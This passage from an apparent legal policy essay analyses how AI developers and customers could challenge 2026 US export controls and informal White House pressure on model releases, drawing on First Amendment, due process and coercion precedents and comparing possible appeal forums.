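Constitutional claims are more promising. Dong (2026) notes in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the export statute does not rule them out. She relies on *Webster v. Doe* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims even though he could not get ordinary review of his dismissal.

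### The customer that sued

Legion Legaltech, an American company that makes software for litigators, lost access to Fable along with everyone else. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. The company sued Lutnick and other defendants in Washington on June 23. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

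Legion argued that no export classification covers a model hosted in the cloud (TechRadar, *'Way out of line'*). It also argued that the order exceeded the export statute and the emergency powers law behind most American sanctions (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and Legion read that exemption as covering Fable and its answers. The company planned to ask the court for a preliminary order because, according to the complaint, competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact" (The Next Web, 2026).

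No judge ruled on any of this. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30, and Legion had dropped its claims by July 7 (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man challenge his placement on the No Fly List even after the government had removed him, because the government had not shown that it wouldn't put him back. In his letter, Lutnick expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls (Baran 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). But Legion had its tool back, so it had little reason to keep paying lawyers.

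Anthropic did not sue over the June order. Its spokesperson said during Legion's suit that the company was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. A developer that will need the same officials' cooperation on its next model has a strong reason not to sue them, so a law that relies on developers to sue may leave unlawful orders unchallenged.

### Free speech: *Bernstein* and *Freedman*

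If releasing a model is speech, a government veto is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedent is a dispute over encryption. In the early 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition, so Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, had to register as an arms dealer and get a license before publishing his encryption program online. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech.

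In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held the licensing rules unconstitutional. The panel objected to officials' nearly unlimited discretion and to the delays. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline, and the applicant could not get judicial review. Much the same features make export licensing a poor model for AI releases.

*Bernstein* is not binding precedent, however. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and regulators loosened the rules before it could, according to the news site SAN (2026). But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech.

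Programmers exchange ideas through source code, but nobody reads a model's weights. According to SAN, Rozenshtein argues that there is no reason to automatically protect the distribution of weights, unlike that of the research papers and code behind them. But developers choose which values a model expresses, and groups that supported Anthropic against the Department of War argued that making Claude express ideas the company rejects is compelled speech.

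A model's answers look more like speech because people read them, and the First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined early in the case to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Even if courts protect models as speech, the reason for a veto will matter. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but upheld a judge's ban on distributing it because of what the program did. A veto based on a model's ability to write working attacks might survive on similar grounds, though one based on the political views in its output probably would not.

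*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets out the procedure a censor must follow. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors, although the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction and required three safeguards:

- The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove that the law does not protect it.
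- Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
- The court must decide promptly.

The justices noted that in one earlier Maryland case the first court ruling had taken four months.

If the full *Freedman* rules applied to AI releases, the government would have to go to court and prove that a model is dangerous, rather than make the developer prove that it is safe and wait for an official's approval. The government might have about two weeks to file, because in *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld customs seizures of obscene material only by reading into the law limits of 14 days to start a case and 60 days to decide it.

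But in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court did not require these safeguards for park permits, because officials did not base their decisions on what people wanted to say. A release law limited to dangerous capabilities has a fair chance of being treated the same way if it sets clear standards and allows judicial review. That is a practical reason to exclude a model's opinions from the release review.

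### Due process: *Ralls*

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. After a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and the company never saw the evidence behind the order.

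The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that they could still review how he had reached it. The court said Ralls was entitled to notice of the official action, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The ruling came nearly two years after Obama's order and did not give the wind farms back to Ralls, which settled in 2015.

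On June 12 Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice and no written evidence, so under *Ralls* it could have argued that it never had a fair chance to respond. The government could have answered that it faced an emergency, since courts sometimes let officials act first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. It could also have cited old rulings that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The foreign-trade argument is weaker for an order that also ended sales to Americans, particularly if Lutnick did tell Amodei that the goal was to take the models offline.

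A developer has a better due process claim for a model already on sale than for one waiting for approval, because due process protects property that a company already has or is legally entitled to, but not the hope of getting a license. A developer waiting for approval might have no protected interest in it if the release law said that the official "may" approve a model, but would have a much stronger claim if the law said that the official "shall" approve any model that meets the standard.

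Customers would have a harder time making a due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no right to a hearing before officials withdrew the home's approval, because the decision affected them only indirectly.

*Ralls* also does not entitle a company to classified evidence, so officials could defeat much of the ruling's purpose by classifying the test results. A release law should let developers' lawyers with security clearances see those results. Congress has long combined secrecy with judicial review in nuclear licensing. Under *42 USC 2231*, the ordinary rules on judicial review apply, and the regulator must set up parallel procedures to protect secret information.

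### When a request becomes coercion

The White House limited GPT-5.6 without issuing an order, so OpenAI had nothing formal to appeal. Courts can still act if a request is really a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but its notices mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and police officers later visited to ask what distributors had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed publications. The Supreme Court found that its compliance was not voluntary and ruled the practice unconstitutional.

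In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief insurance regulator, had offered to go easy on the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go forward. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten government action to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

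By these criteria, the GPT-5.6 request looks fairly coercive. The two White House offices that made it had no licensing power, but according to SAN, Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' approval before even a limited launch. Lutnick had just used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI's stated reason for complying suggests it expected trouble if it refused. But nobody has published evidence that an official told OpenAI what would happen if it refused. Kessler's remark about his bureau's "tools" came after the launch, so it is better evidence about later requests than about this one.

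OpenAI would also have had to show that the pressure was aimed at speech, which depends on whether a model counts as speech. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* do not protect companies against pressure over ordinary products. A customer would also have had to prove that the government, rather than OpenAI, caused its loss of access. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their social media posts lost for much the same reason.

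A retaliation claim does not depend on whether models are protected speech, because the speech at issue is the company's own criticism of the government. Judge Lin accepted such a claim in the Department of War case. EFF, a digital rights group, describes the June export controls as a further step in the administration's campaign against Anthropic. To make a retaliation claim about the June order, Anthropic would have needed evidence about Lutnick's or Trump's motives. Rozenshtein quotes Hegseth celebrating the order, but Hegseth did not issue it.

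Even a successful claim may come too late to help. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A release law could prevent many of these disputes by requiring officials to make every request in writing and to state that refusal will have no consequences. Officials who are unwilling to state this should have to issue an order that the company can appeal.

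### Where a developer could appeal

Fable was offline for 19 days, more than a fifth of the time between its release and its successor's. A six-month appeal is therefore useless for most models, even if the developer wins.

| Forum | Likely speed | Expertise | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Days if it wants to; no firm limit otherwise | Good access to the testers and secret evidence | Can restore the model at once, but must admit its own mistake |
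| Expert tribunal | Two to four weeks with a legal deadline | The best on disputed tests | Can order a new test or a limited release |
| Court set up for secret evidence | Days for an emergency order | Good on secrecy and law; needs technical advisers | Can suspend the order |
| Ordinary federal court | Days or weeks for a preliminary order; months or years for a final one | Good on law, weak on tests | Can suspend or set aside the order; rarely awards money |

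**The agency.** Commerce's regulations let companies appeal many export decisions to the under secretary who heads BIS, Kessler. Even if that route covers a letter like Anthropic's, he would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick. The rules call for a decision within a "reasonable time" but set no deadline. Moloney (2025) finds long delays and little transparency in Commerce's export blacklist, and recommends giving listed companies factual reasons and a more realistic timetable for removal. An internal appeal is worth having for simple mistakes, but the developer should be able to move on after a few days.

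Appeals could go to an expert tribunal like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards, which usually have one legal member and two technical ones. Such a board could judge whether a jailbreak test was sound, but its decisions probably could not be final within the executive branch. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the head of the patent office must be able to review the decisions of its expert judges. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably also dismiss whoever made the final decision.

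Appeals involving secret evidence could go to a court like the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance warrants. That court consists of 11 federal judges whom the chief justice selects. It has staff and premises for handling secrets, but it usually hears only the government. A court for AI releases would also have to hear the developer, through lawyers with clearances, and appoint its own technical experts. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days. An AI law could likewise end any emergency suspension after seven days unless the government had asked the court to extend it. The developer would then not have to decide whether to sue the officials it depends on.

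Ordinary federal courts can move quickly. Anthropic sued the Department of War in March and won a preliminary order the same month. But that case did not involve the export statute's exemption from review. Judges may also hesitate to restore a model when officials warn of an attack and the contrary evidence is technical. They are best suited to hear later appeals on points of law.

Because compensation is rarely available, a tribunal needs remedies that take effect while the model still has customers. It could let vetted users keep access during the appeal, or order the disputed test repeated within a week. Its findings should also apply to the developer's next model if the same safeguard is in dispute. Otherwise officials could lose a case over one model and raise the same objection to its successor.

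In the European Union, a developer can challenge a binding Commission decision at the General Court, normally within two months, and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The Commission might argue that a "request" to withdraw a model under Article 93 is not a binding decision, but a developer could answer that ignoring it can lead to a fine. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before the Commission acts, the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

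Filing a challenge does not suspend the decision. The developer has to ask the court's president for interim relief and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales usually don't qualify unless they threaten the company's survival, which would be hard for a large developer to show. The court also has a fast-track procedure, but the ruling in *Schneider Electric v. Commission* (2002), a merger case that used it, still took about ten months.
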